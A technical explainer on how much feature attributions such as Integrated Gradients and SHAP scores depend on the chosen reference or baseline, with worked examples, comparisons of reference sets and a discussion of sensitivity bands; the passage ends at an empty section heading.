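# Reporting how much a feature attribution depends on its reference

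## What an attribution is measured against

A feature attribution explains a single prediction of a machine-learning model. The model takes an input made up of features (a loan applicant's income, age and debts, or the pixels of a photograph) and returns a number, such as the probability that the applicant will default. The attribution gives each feature a score, and the scores together divide up the prediction. A feature's score is positive if it pushed the number up and negative if it pushed the number down. For an image, the scores are usually shown as a heatmap. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, describe how such explanations are used in lending, healthcare and public services to justify decisions to the people affected, guide human reviewers and help demonstrate compliance.

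An applicant's income can raise or lower a prediction only relative to some other income, which someone has to supply. The *reference*, which many papers call the *baseline*, is the input or set of inputs that provides this comparison value. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) included the reference in their definition of an attribution, arguing that when people blame an outcome on a cause, they implicitly imagine the cause absent.

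A reference is also a mechanical necessity, because a model built for four features will not run on three. To remove a feature, we have to put another value in its place. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) point out in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks* that this value must itself be a legal input, so a black pixel that stands for "missing" is the same input as a pixel that really is black.

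The reference is often a sample of inputs, called *background data*. In *The Explanation Game*, Merrick and Taly (2019) explained a credit model's rejection of a high-income borrower twice, comparing the borrower first with all applications in the data and then with only the accepted ones. Credit score, income and debt-to-income ratio all received attributions of 0.00 in the first comparison. In the second, they received 0.02, 0.02 and 0.03, for a prediction of 0.28.

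The last term is the *completion operator*, the rule for filling in the features the analyst treats as absent. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) defines it as a function that takes an input and a list of features and returns the input with those features replaced, for instance by noise or by inpainting (generating a plausible patch from the surroundings). Analysts have many operators to choose from, even for one kind of data. In *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI*, Schlegel and Hänsch (2026) studied a model that detects floods in radar images and filled the hidden regions in five ways, including with a constant value, with a substituted patch and by shuffling the region's own pixels.

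### The formulas

Write $f$ for the model, $x$ for the input, $r$ for the reference and $\phi_i$ for the score of feature $i$. The two methods below both obey a bookkeeping rule called completeness:

$$\sum_i \phi_i = f(x) - f(r)$$

The scores sum to the prediction minus the reference prediction, $f(r)$, so they divide up the prediction itself only when $f(r)$ is zero. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (Taimeskhanov and Garreau, 2025) shows that completeness without a reference leads to a contradiction. For example, if a model returns 5 for every input, no feature affects the output, so every score should be zero, but completeness would require the scores to sum to 5.

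Integrated Gradients, the method of Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, works on models with slopes, such as neural networks:

$$\phi_i = (x_i - r_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(r + \alpha(x - r)\big)\,d\alpha$$

Integrated gradients averages the slope of the output with respect to feature $i$ along a straight line from the reference to the input, then multiplies that average by the feature's input value minus its reference value. A feature whose value equals its reference value therefore scores zero, however the model uses it. The average is an integral, which computers approximate with a sum over points on the line. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the result within 5 per cent, and they advise developers to check that the scores add up as completeness requires.

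The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it splits a payoff among players. Here the players are the $d$ features, $N$ is the set of all of them, and a *value function* $v(S)$ stands for the model's output when only the features in the subset $S$ are present:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d - |S| - 1)!}{d!}\,\big(v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big)$$

*The many Shapley values for model explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) gives an equivalent calculation that is easier to picture. Features are added one at a time, and the change in the value when feature $i$ is added is averaged over all possible orders. SHAP, the best-known software for such explanations, is named after the Shapley value.

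The formula leaves open what $v(S)$ is when some features are absent. Three answers are common, and Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, set them side by side. The single-reference value function takes the absent features from one fixed input:

$$v(S) = f(x_S, r_{\bar S})$$

Here $x_S$ means the present features at their actual values and $r_{\bar S}$ the absent ones at their reference values. The marginal value function draws the absent features from a random background input $R$ and averages the predictions:

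$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\left[f(x_S, R_{\bar S})\right]$$

The conditional value function also averages, but only over inputs that agree with $x$ on the features that are present:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\left[f(R) \mid R_S = x_S\right]$$

With either average, the mean prediction over the background replaces $f(r)$ in the completeness rule. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, note that the marginal and conditional versions agree only when the features are independent, which real features seldom are.

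A toy model from Merrick and Taly shows how much they can differ. It screens applicants for a removals firm on two yes-or-no features, being male and being a good lifter. Half the applicants are men who lift well, 40 per cent are men who do not, and 10 per cent are women who do not. The model recommends every man and no woman. For a man who lifts well, the prediction is 1 and the average is 0.9, so the features share 0.1. The marginal version assigns all of it to sex. The conditional version assigns 0.05 to each feature, because every good lifter in this population is a man. Once $v$ includes "lifts well", the expected prediction therefore rises from 0.9 to 1, even though the model does not use lifting. When the reference is one woman who does not lift well, sex scores 1 and lifting 0.

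Merrick and Taly consider this a flaw in the conditional version because it hides the fact that a model decides on sex alone. Chen and colleagues find it useful because shared credit can expose a model that depends on a protected characteristic through a correlated feature. They also note that marginal draws create combinations of features that may never occur in reality. Conditional scores are harder to compute because few people in any dataset match an applicant on every retained feature. Analysts generally have to fit another model to estimate the expectation, and that model becomes part of the completion operator.

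### One prediction, two references

Four features and a pencil are enough to see the effect of the reference. Take the model

$$f = 2a + b - 3c + 0.4d$$

at the input (3, 4, 1, 6), where it returns 6 + 4 − 3 + 2.4 = 9.4. The slopes of a linear model are the same everywhere, so the integral in Integrated Gradients is just the weight, and each score is the weight times the distance between input and reference. The single-reference Shapley value comes out the same, because adding a feature changes the output by the same amount whichever features are already in.

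| Feature | Weight | Input | Score against (0, 0, 0, 0) | Score against (2.5, 1, 3, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 2 | 3 | 6 | 1 |
| b | 1 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| c | −3 | 1 | −3 | 6 |
| d | 0.4 | 6 | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| Sum of scores | | | 9.4 | 11.6 |
| Reference prediction | | | 0 | −2.2 |

With the zero reference, *a* ranks first and *c* has a negative score. With the other reference, *c* ranks first with a positive score and *a* ranks last. The sign of *c*'s score changes because the model penalises *c*, so its value of 1 lowers the prediction relative to a reference value of 0 and raises it relative to 3. Both columns satisfy completeness exactly, since the scores sum to the difference between 9.4 and 0 in the first and between 9.4 and −2.2 in the second.

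The model fits on one line and has nothing wrong with it, and changing the attribution method would not help. Ancona and colleagues proved that, with a zero reference, Integrated Gradients, simple occlusion and three other methods give identical scores on a linear model. A broader result from Taimeskhanov and Garreau implies that any method must return weight times distance from the reference here if it obeys completeness, gives zero to unused features and assigns a sum of models the sum of their attributions. If both references serve together as background data, the marginal Shapley scores are the averages of the two columns (3.5, 3.5, 1.5 and 2). *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) notes that, for a linear model, the average reference gives the same scores.

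Attributions measured against zero can depend on how the data are coded, so zero is not a neutral reference. Chen and colleagues show this with a linear model that uses height, weight and gender. If male is coded as 0, a man's gender scores 0 against the zero reference. If male is coded as 1 and the model's weights change to match, it scores −10, although the man, the model's behaviour and the prediction are the same. Analysts who multiply each coefficient by the feature's value, or each slope by the input, are also comparing with zero, even if they don't say so. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (Higgs, Jones and colleagues, 2026) adds that on standardised data this zero is the average input.

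Higgs and colleagues also show the effect on a model that cannot be understood by inspection. They trained a neural network to forecast the Lorenz-63 system, a chaotic system of three variables whose states trace out two lobes, and applied Integrated Gradients to the network. With the average state as reference, the importance scores were roughly alike on the two lobes. With an extreme state at the edge of the left lobe as reference, the scores were close to zero near that state and grew towards the right. "Neither picture is wrong", they write. A variable may look important only because it lies furthest from its reference value.

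### How the issue came to notice

Researchers recognized early on that the reference was a choice. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan recommended a reference with a prediction near zero and no signal in it, such as a black image, and Ancona and colleagues called zero "reasonable, although arbitrary". Merrick and Taly went further in 2019 and argued that whoever wants the explanation should choose the references deliberately. Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee brought the problem to a wider audience in January 2020 with *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, an article in the online machine-learning journal Distill. They asked whether Integrated Gradients is sensitive to its reference and compared several references on the same photographs. They also gave an example that doesn't involve images: a patient with a blood sugar level of zero would be dying, yet an all-zero reference gives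 that feature an attribution of zero. Averaging over many references, they noted, still requires someone to choose the distribution the references come from. According to Schlegel and Hänsch, Mamalakis and colleagues raised the issue in climate science in 2023 and suggested matching the reference to the scientific question.

### Other reasons for scores to move

Schlegel and Hänsch use "disagreement" both for score differences caused by switching methods and for those caused by changing a setting within one method. *Reference sensitivity* is a narrower term for how much an attribution changes across a set of references and completion operators while the model and the input stay fixed. (In this literature, "sensitivity" can also mean the slope of the output at the input, or the rule that a feature which changes the prediction must not score zero.) Four other things also change scores, and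 more computing power or a better-trained model may reduce some of these effects without changing reference sensitivity.

Of the other sources of variation, sampling noise is the easiest to mistake for dependence on the reference. The number of model evaluations needed for exact Shapley values doubles with each added feature, so software estimates the values from random samples, and two runs can differ. Hwang and colleagues show this with a credit model that rejects an applicant with high confidence. They explain the same decision twice. The top features are credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration in the first run, and savings, checking account and credit history in the second. Larger samples reduce this kind of variation, but they would not reduce the variation in the four-feature example, where every score is exact.

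Drawing another hundred background rows from the same training data produces sampling noise, but replacing a background of all applicants with one of accepted applicants changes the reference. Condensing the background into a few cluster centres with the k-means algorithm, a common shortcut, also changes the reference, so the scores measure a different quantity. Hwang and colleagues found that this shortcut made repeated runs more alike but could move the scores far from those of the full background.

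Retraining changes the model itself. Two training runs can produce similarly accurate models that use the features differently, and a faithful attribution should then differ too. In tests by Hwang and colleagues, retraining generally changed the scores more than rerunning the explanation did on small datasets, but less on large ones.

Sensitivity to small input changes is a separate matter, because the reference stays fixed while $x$ changes. In the four-feature example, raising *b* from 4 to 4.1 adds 0.1 to its score under either reference. The attribution is stable under this small change to the input but still reverses when the reference changes, so a test of one kind of stability cannot replace a test of the other.

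Switching method can change the scores even when the reference stays the same. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan give the example of a model that returns the smaller of two numbers, with input (1, 3) and reference (0, 0). Integrated Gradients assigns the whole output of 1 to the first feature, because the first number is the smaller one all along the straight line from the reference to the input. The Shapley value assigns one half to each feature. In practice, switching method often changes the reference too, because one method compares with zero by construction and another with background data. Comparing methods at their default references therefore mixes the effect of the method with the effect of the reference. When Higgs and colleagues used the same average state as the reference for Integrated Gradients and SHAP, the two methods produced similar patterns on the Lorenz network.

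## Choosing the references and completion operators to compare

The choice of references can largely determine the result. In the four-feature example, an analyst who lists only references with a *c* below 1 will always find a negative score for *c* and can call its sign stable. If the list also includes a reference with a *c* of 1,000, the score for that reference is 2,997. Both lists are mathematically valid, so the analyst has to justify the choice on grounds other than the scores.

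To build a defensible reference set, the analyst first writes down the question that the explanation should answer and lists the contrasts that answer it. The analyst then adds the technical alternatives that other analysts would commonly use, removes unsuitable candidates with a reason for each, and finalizes the list before computing any attributions.

### From a question to a contrast

The question "Why did the model reject this applicant?" doesn't specify what to compare the applicant with. *Rational Shapley Values* (Watson, 2022) defines which reference inputs are relevant to the person asking. They must have the alternative outcome the person has in mind, suitable values for any features the person wants to hold fixed, and a stated distribution for the rest. For example, a comparison with the mean of the data cannot tell someone with an average credit score why it isn't better than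 average. They may also want a comparison only with people of similar age and income, which effectively sets the attribution scores of those two features to zero.

The distribution of the absent features is a separate choice. Besides marginal and conditional draws, Watson considers interventional ones, which use a causal model to predict how the absent features would change if someone set the present ones to their values. Watson thinks none of the three is better in general, because each suits a different question. Someone auditing the model itself can usually treat the features as independent, but someone advising an applicant on what to change has to account for one feature's effect on another. Sarpong and Commey, however, call the marginal version "interventional", so it is safer to print the formula along with the name.

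With more than two classes, the alternative outcome needs its own reference. Shih, Tien and Karnin (2021), in *GANMEX*, use the example of a classifier for apples, oranges and bananas. Roundness may explain why the classifier chose apple, but not why it chose apple over orange, since both are round. A common shortcut is to attribute the difference between the two class scores and keep a black image as the reference. Shih and colleagues argue that subtracting the orange score changes very little, because that score probably stays near zero all the way from the black image to the apple. They want the reference to be a realistic image that the classifier labels as an orange but that otherwise resembles the apple as closely as possible.

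### Candidates for tables, images and text

The technical alternatives come from common practice, and each one carries an assumption about what a missing feature looks like. For tables, Haug, Zürn and colleagues (2021), in *On Baselines for Local Feature Attributions*, compared six:

- **A constant, usually zero.** This assumes that zero means "nothing there". It fails for a categorical column coded 0 to 3, where 0 is simply one of the categories.
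- **A sample of training rows.** This assumes that the training data are the right population for the comparison.
- **Gaussian noise centred on the row's own values.** This assumes that a disturbed value is as good as a missing one. If the noise is weak, the reference prediction stays close to the prediction itself and there is little left to divide up.
- **Uniform noise over each column's valid range.** This assumes that every value in the range is equally plausible.
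- **A blurred copy of the row.** This assumes that neighbouring columns are related. The order of columns in a table is usually arbitrary, so Haug and colleagues averaged the blur over 1,000 shuffled orders.
- **The observation furthest from the row.** This assumes that the opposite of an input is informative, although it may just be an outlier.

They tested these references with four attribution methods on five datasets, including credit-card fraud, spam and the COMPAS data on reoffending. For each combination, they replaced the highest-scoring features with random noise and measured the fall in the model's F1 score, a measure of classification performance suited to unbalanced classes. A steep fall suggests that the attribution found features the model uses. No reference was best in every case. Training rows, Gaussian noise, constants and blur did well on average, while uniform noise and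 the furthest observation often did not clearly beat a random control. Haug and colleagues suspect this is because both produce values unlike those of real rows.

The models were deliberately small, and the authors warn that their findings may not hold in general. They also point out that uniform noise had done well in Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee's earlier tests on photographs. Poor results on tables are therefore a reason to examine a candidate closely before using it on tables, but they are little evidence of how it will do on images.

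*BEE* (Barkan, Elisha and colleagues, 2025) reviews the usual references for images. With a black reference, black pixels may get no importance even when they make up the object. A blurred copy favours fine detail, because a pixel that resembles its neighbours hardly changes under blurring. Random noise avoids that bias. Real training images look natural, but Shih and colleagues found two drawbacks. The nearest training image from another class is often quite distant from the input, and averaging over many training images can come close to using a uniform one, because the objects sit in different places. *Back to the Baseline* lists eleven operators, including the image's own average colour, shuffled pixels, and scrambled frequencies.

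A model may confidently classify a picture that looks empty to a person. In the experiments for *Back to the Baseline*, the image classifier ResNet50 confidently assigned classes to several pictures made entirely of filler. The reference prediction is therefore worth recording for every candidate. If the model confidently classifies a grey square as a particular object, an attribution against that square is a contrast with that object.

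Inpainting produces the most natural-looking images but makes the strongest assumption, that the surroundings do not contain the evidence being removed. *Back to the Baseline* illustrates the problem with a classifier that recognises huskies by the snow behind them. An inpainting model replaces removed snow with more snow, and it fills the space left by a removed dog with snow too, which adds to the evidence for a husky. Shih and colleagues also worry that the resulting map may depend more on the generator than on the classifier. Someone who suspects that a model relies on backgrounds should leave inpainting out, or include it and flag the problem.

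Text has no obvious zero value. A language model represents each token (a word or a piece of one) as a list of numbers called an embedding, and an all-zero embedding generally corresponds to no token. Some models learn by filling in blanks and have a special mask token for the hidden word. The mask token is a reasonable filler for those models, but it is an unfamiliar word for a model trained without it. Deleting the word shifts the position of every later word and may leave a broken sentence. A language model can generate a substitute, but a likely substitute often means much the same as the original, which is the same problem as in the husky example. Sarpong and Commey also mention a paraphrase as a possible reference. Since a paraphrase keeps the meaning, it suits a question about wording better than one about content.

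### Why a faithfulness test cannot make the choice

Testing every candidate and keeping the winner would be convenient. The two most popular tests of faithfulness, or how well an attribution reflects what the model does, are deletion and insertion. Deletion replaces the features with filler one at a time, highest score first, and adds up the model's outputs along the way. A low total is good because it means the output fell quickly. Insertion starts from an input made entirely of filler and restores the features in the same order, so a high total is good.

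Both tests need a completion operator of their own. The four-feature model shows what follows from that. Its scores against the zero reference put the features in the order *a, b, d, c*, and its scores against (2.5, 1, 3, 2) put them in the order *c, b, d, a*. These are the deletion totals:

| Order of removal | Test fills in (0, 0, 0, 0) | Test fills in (2.5, 1, 3, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| *a, b, d, c* (scores against zero) | −0.2 | 15.4 |
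| *c, b, d, a* (scores against the other reference) | 26.8 | 0.4 |

Each attribution scores best, by a wide margin, on the test that uses its own reference. In the bottom left cell, for instance, the test begins by setting *c* to zero, which raises the output from 9.4 to 12.4 when it should fall.

*Back to the Baseline* documents the same dependence in real networks. Its first experiment used over 2,000 ImageNet photographs to rank more than 15 attribution methods by deletion. The larger runs covered 14,000 explanations and 11 operators for ResNet50, then 6,000 explanations and nine operators for a vision transformer. In both networks, the deletion ranking changed so much with the operator that someone could pick an operator to favour a particular method.

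Insertion looked much steadier on ResNet50, but for a bad reason. It starts from pure filler, so it mostly rewards methods that quickly restore something the network can recognise. About 80 per cent of the insertion score came from images unlike the training data, judged by distance to the nearest training image in the network's internal features, whereas about 80 per cent of the deletion score came from images close to the data. On the vision transformer, even the insertion ranking moved somewhat.

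The paper also works out the best order of removal for linear models. With zero as the filler, the best order ranks features by weight times value, as Integrated Gradients and occlusion do. With uniform noise added to each feature, the best order depends only on the weights. The paper concludes that Saliency and SmoothGrad, which return the weights of a linear model, are then the best methods. That proof has a sign error. Noise between 0 and 1 increases the features, so removing them in ascending order of weight gives the lowest total, and Saliency would be best only if the noise decreased them. The main point still holds, because the best order depends on the operator either way.

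*Back to the Baseline* sets two conditions for a completion operator that could settle the choice. The operator should remove the information in the region it fills, which the experiments measured by the fall in the network's outputs, and it should keep the image close to the training data. None of the existing operators met both conditions, and the fixed fillers that removed more information also pushed the images further from the data. The paper proposes a new filler, an image optimised so that the network's second-to-last layer returns zeros, and this improved the trade-off. But the filler differs from one network to the next, so two models would no longer share a reference, and the optimiser may not find the best solution.

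Martino and Tschiatschek (2026), in *FRInGe*, saw the same effect in their benchmark. Their insertion and deletion tests used blur as the filler, and Blur Integrated Gradients, whose reference is a blurred image, scored best among the existing methods on both. On the ResNet-18 network, it scored 0.563 for insertion, ahead of 0.492 for their main method. They suggest that it may have scored well because its blur matches the test's.

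Barkan and colleagues, by contrast, report that the trends in their results stayed the same when they changed the filler in the tests. However, their method selects the attribution that scores best on a given test, which may be why it still outscores the other methods.

An analyst cannot use a faithfulness test to choose between references, because setting up the test requires making the same choice. The test can still show that an attribution does no better than chance under a particular operator.

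### Is a spread between references a defect?

Sarpong and Commey count dependence on the reference as a failure only if researchers do not state their reference or if they present the attribution as canonical. Otherwise, they write, "baseline dependence is the correct behaviour". In their example, a model multiplies two features, and the input is (1, 1). With (0, 0) as the reference, Integrated Gradients gives each feature one half. With (1, 0), it gives the first feature 0 and the second feature 1, because only the second has changed. Both attributions are correct, but they explain changes from different references.

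This is correct for claims about a single contrast. In Merrick and Taly's example, a rejected borrower's debt-to-income ratio scored 0.03 against accepted applications and 0.00 against all applications. The claim "Compared with accepted applications, the ratio added 0.03 to the prediction" is true regardless of the score against all applications.

"The model rejected the borrower because of their debts" names no contrast, and most readers would take it as a statement about what the model relies on. Sarpong and Commey hold that when two attributions rest on different choices, their disagreement reflects the choices and not the model. If so, an attribution that rests on one choice cannot establish much about the model either. The claim needs support from every contrast that a reader could reasonably have in mind, and here one of the two obvious contrasts provides none.

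Some spread remains even after the analyst names a contrast. "Accepted applications" could mean a random sample of them, their average, or the one most like the borrower's, and few people who ask the question have any of these in mind. If the answers differ, the analyst cannot attribute the difference to a change of question. It therefore helps to group the reference set by contrast, because differences within a group limit what the analyst can say about that contrast, while differences between groups limit only broader claims about the model.

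### Averaging over references, or finding a better one

Another response is to get rid of the spread. Expected Gradients, a method by Erion and colleagues, averages Integrated Gradients over references drawn from the data:

$$\phi_i = \mathbb{E}_{r,\,\alpha}\left[(x_i - r_i)\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(r + \alpha(x - r)\big)\right]$$

Here $r$ is a random training input and $\alpha$ is a random number between 0 and 1. Averaging keeps any single odd row from dominating the result, and with enough draws, two analysts who use the same data will get nearly the same scores.

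Averaging scores across references hides disagreement between them. In the four-feature example, a reader who sees only the average score of 1.5 for *c* would take it for a minor feature that raised the prediction, although its score is larger in magnitude in both comparisons and has opposite signs. Martino and Tschiatschek mention recent work that weights candidate references by their suitability, but a weighted average can also hide disagreement, and the analyst then has to justify the weights.

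Their own method, FRInGe, defines "no information" as a prediction that gives every class the same probability, rather than as a blank image. This moves the reference from the input to the output. The algorithm starts at the real image and changes it in small steps so that the prediction moves towards this even split, adding up the slopes along the way. They compared FRInGe with ten existing methods on six networks. On five of the networks, it had the best average for a measure of how well the size of the scores tracks the model's confidence during insertion.

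Using an image with an evenly split prediction as the reference settles what a blank input means for an image classifier, so nobody has to defend black over grey. But Martino and Tschiatschek acknowledge that the even split is one option among several, and that an analyst could use a tie between two classes instead. Many different images can also produce an even split. Which one the algorithm moves towards depends on the settings for step size and smoothness, and it may stop before the prediction is even. The scores then add up to the difference in the model's output between the original image and the image where the algorithm stopped. Anyone who uses the method should publish that final image and its prediction, since they are the reference in practice.

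BEE goes furthest towards optimising the choice of reference. It uses five types (constant, blur, uniform noise, noise centred on the input, and training data) and learns which type tends to score well for a given image on a given test. It then samples eight references by default, computes a map for each and keeps the map with the best score. Barkan and colleagues report that BEE beat every method they compared it with on all eight of their tests.

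*BEE* also reports that the best type of reference varies with the test. Noise centred on the input produced the winning map in 56 per cent of cases on a test of how often the model's confidence rises, but in only 19 per cent on deletion. Uniform noise won in 33 per cent of cases on the confidence test and 51 per cent on deletion. The selected map may satisfy someone who wants a high score on one of these tests, but the seven discarded maps are more useful to a reader who wants to know how much the explanation depends on the reference. Because the method adapts the reference to each image, two explanations from the same model may also use different references.

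Averaged and optimised references therefore belong in the reference set as candidates, next to the individual references and not in place of them.

### Drawing the boundary and fixing the list

A set of references or operators that is too narrow makes an explanation look steadier than it is. Blücher and colleagues proposed a combined measure, insertion minus deletion, to remove dependence on the operator, and it ranked methods fairly consistently in their tests. *Back to the Baseline* tested the measure with 10 operators and 12 attribution methods and found the ranking unstable again. The paper attributes the difference to the earlier tests' lack of operators that remove a lot of information.

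A set of references is less varied than it looks if some of them are near-duplicates. Haug and colleagues found that constant and blurred references performed almost identically on tabular data, because a strong blur pulls a row towards a constant. Agreement among five constant and blurred references is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among five dissimilar ones.

If the set is too wide, a single reference with an impossible value can make every score look unreliable, as the *c* of 1,000 did. It also gives anyone who presents a poor explanation the excuse that everything depends on the reference. A sound reason for excluding a reference concerns the reference itself: it breaks the coding of a column, produces inputs that cannot occur, or defines a comparison that nobody asked for. Strange attributions are not a sound reason, because the comparison is supposed to find them.

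For a rejected loan applicant who asks "why me and not them?", the list might look like this:

| Candidate | Reason | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample of accepted applicants | Answers the question directly | Keep |
| Accepted applicant most like this one | Another reading of the same question | Keep |
| Accepted applicants of similar age and income | Same question, with two features held fixed | Keep |
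| Random sample of all applicants | Different contrast, but a common default | Keep as a separate group |
| All zeros | Zero is a category code in several columns | Exclude |
| Uniform noise | Creates applicants who could not exist | Exclude |
| Blur | The columns have no natural order | Exclude |

Each remaining entry also needs a completion operator. If the question does not determine whether to use marginal or conditional draws, the set should include both.

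The analyst should save this table, with a date, before computing the first attribution, and publish the excluded rows along with the others. Otherwise readers cannot tell whether a row was excluded on principle or for convenience. Sometimes the results reveal a gap, for example when the reference prediction equals the applicant's and there is no difference to attribute. The analyst can then add another reference and mark it as a later addition.

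## Computing the change and separating it from sampling noise

After fixing the reference set, the analyst can run the explainer once for each entry and compare the scores. But two runs can differ because their references differ or because the software randomly drew different rows and subsets of features. Repeated runs help to distinguish these causes, as does a mathematical property of Shapley scores that lets the analyst examine how individual rows in a background contribute to the scores.

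### One background, many single references

A marginal Shapley score against a whole background is the average of the scores against its individual rows. The linear four-feature example behaved this way, and Merrick and Taly proved that every model does:

$$\phi_i(x; D) = \mathbb{E}_{R \sim D}\left[\phi_i(x; R)\right]$$

Here $D$ is the distribution that supplies the references, and $\phi_i(x; R)$ is the score of feature $i$ when a single row $R$ is the reference. The result follows because the marginal value function is by definition the average of the single-reference value functions, and the Shapley formula only subtracts values and adds up the differences with fixed weights. Averaging the values first therefore gives the same result as averaging the scores afterwards.

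Averaging the background inputs into a single reference can change the scores. *Explaining Models by Propagating Shapley Values of Local Components* (2019) notes that an earlier SHAP method for neural networks used the average input as its only reference. It shows that getting the scores for a background requires explaining the input against each background row and then averaging the results.

The single-reference scores need no extra predictions. The software finds the value of a coalition (a subset of features that counts as present) by filling in the absent features from each background row and averaging the resulting predictions. The single-reference scores use the same predictions before averaging.

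KernelSHAP, the version of SHAP that works with any model, makes this easy. It computes the values of many coalitions and fits a weighted linear regression to them. The regression coefficients are the scores. Jullum, Olsen and colleagues (2025), in *shapr*, describe the solution as a matrix multiplied by a column of coalition values. The matrix depends only on the chosen coalitions, so they can explain many predictions at once by giving each its own column. An analyst can instead give each background row its own column, and the resulting scores will average exactly to the usual KernelSHAP scores.

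The one exception is when the regression includes a penalty, for instance one that pushes small scores to zero, which Covert and Lee (2020) mention in *Improving KernelSHAP* that the SHAP software can add. With such a penalty, the scores are no longer a fixed matrix times the values, so the average may not match. The analyst should turn the penalty off for this purpose.

### Four comparisons, three methods

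A second hiring model from Merrick and Taly shows what the average can hide. The removals firm has the same applicants as before, but the model recommends only men who lift well. The input (1, 1) is one of these men, and his prediction is 1. There are four possible references.

If the reference is a woman who does not lift well, (0, 0), neither feature alone raises the prediction from 0 to 1. Whichever feature is changed second raises it, so each scores 0.5. If the reference is a woman who lifts well, (0, 1), only sex differs, so sex scores 1. If it is a man who does not lift well, (1, 0), only lifting differs, so lifting scores 1. If it is another man who lifts well, neither feature differs, so both score 0.

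Three methods weight these comparisons differently. KernelSHAP uses the actual applicants. QII draws each absent feature separately from its own column, which removes the association between sex and lifting. IME, as Merrick and Taly interpret it, gives every possible combination the same weight.

| Reference (male, lifts well) | Score for male | Score for lifting | Weight in KernelSHAP | Weight in QII | Weight in IME |
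|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| (1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| Weighted score for male | | | 0.05 | 0.075 | 0.375 |
| Weighted score for lifting | | | 0.45 | 0.475 | 0.375 |
| Male's share of the total | | | 10% | 14% | 50% |

The weighted scores match the ones Merrick and Taly report for the three methods. The totals differ because the average prediction over the references differs, so it is fairer to compare each feature's share of the total. Being male accounts for a tenth of the total under KernelSHAP and half under IME.

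All three methods agree on each individual comparison and differ only in the weights. Most of the gap in their results comes from one row of the table, the woman who lifts well. No such woman exists in this population, so KernelSHAP gives that reference no weight, while IME gives it a quarter. It contributes 0.25 of the 0.375 that IME assigns to being male. Whether IME is wrong to count it depends on the question. Someone who asks how the firm would treat a woman who lifts well needs this comparison, which the data on past applicants cannot supply.

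Stored single-reference scores can be reused for several entries of a reference set. An analyst who has explained a borrower's rejection against 1,000 random applicants can average the scores over just the accepted applicants, or just those close to the borrower's age, without calling the model again. These averages will be noisier than the average over all 1,000 because they use fewer rows.

### Why conditional scores do not split up

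This result does not apply to the conditional value function, because the decomposition requires a fixed reference population and the conditional value function changes the population from one coalition to the next. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* describes the calculation as a filter, in which adding a feature to the coalition removes the rows that do not match the input on that feature. In the hiring example, the average prediction is 0.5 over all applicants, 0.56 over the men and 1 over the good lifters.

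No choice of weights can fix this for the earlier model, which recommends every man and ignores lifting. Lifting scores 0 against each of the four references, so every weighted average of those scores is also 0, but its conditional score is 0.05.

The filter can also leave almost no rows to average. If every value in the input is unique in the data, as often happens with continuous measurements, only the input matches once a single feature is present. The first feature in any order then receives all the credit, and after averaging over the orders, every feature has the same score regardless of the model. Sundararajan and Najmi tried counting rows within 0.1 or 0.2 standard deviations of the input as matches, but the scores then depended on the width.

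An analyst who includes conditional draws therefore has to run the explainer separately for each entry and report any matching width. This affects fewer analysts than the theory might suggest, because almost all the packages Jullum and colleagues reviewed compute only marginal scores. Their own package, shapr, specialises in conditional scores.

### A confidence interval is not a sensitivity band

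A background is usually a sample, so its average score has a margin of error. Merrick and Taly calculate it from the single-reference scores:

$$\bar\phi_i \pm 1.96\,\frac{s_i}{\sqrt{n}}$$

Here $\bar\phi_i$ is the average score of feature $i$, $n$ is the number of sampled references and $s_i$ is the standard deviation of the scores across them. The standard error is $s_i/\sqrt{n}$. In repeated samples from the same distribution, about 95 per cent of such intervals would contain the true average.

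Under the KernelSHAP distribution, the lifting score in the hiring example averages 0.45 and has a standard deviation of 0.47. With 100 references, the standard error is 0.047 and the interval runs from about 0.36 to 0.54. With 10,000, the standard error falls to 0.0047 and the interval narrows to about 0.44 to 0.46. This narrower interval locates the average precisely, but it contains none of the scores that individual comparisons produce, which are still 0, 0.5 and 1.

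A sensitivity band shows how much an attribution changes with the reference, and its width depends on what the analyst counts as an entry. The band for lifting runs from 0 to 1 if each of the four people is an entry, and from 0.375 to 0.475 if the entries are the three methods' backgrounds. More sampling would not narrow either band, and the analyst has to state which one the report shows.

The same thing happens with real data. Merrick and Taly trained a model to predict hourly bicycle rentals and explained its prediction of 210 for nine o'clock one evening. The hour of the day scored 3 against the full data, but it had the largest absolute score in more than 60 per cent of the single-reference comparisons. With 100 references, the confidence interval for its score ran from −36 to 15, which implies a standard deviation of about 130 rentals across references. With the full test set, the interval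 shrank to between 0.0 and 5.1, and a reader who saw only that interval would conclude that the hour hardly mattered.

Merrick and Taly then used k-means to sort the single-reference scores into five groups. One group contained 28 per cent of the references and had an average prediction of 28 rentals. Compared with those hours, the time of day added 140 rentals. Another group contained about 10 per cent of the references and had an average prediction of 375 rentals. Compared with those hours, the time of day subtracted 247. The evening is busier than some hours and quieter than others, and the two effects nearly cancel out.

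Even more advanced statistical methods do not make the interval cover the choice of reference. *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (Whitehouse, Sawarni and Syrgkanis, 2026) constructs confidence intervals for summaries of SHAP scores over a whole population, such as the average absolute score. These intervals account for the uncertainty from estimating the underlying relationship from data, but they take the reference distribution as given. A different reference distribution would define a different target, which the original interval might not contain.

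### Noise from rows and noise from coalitions

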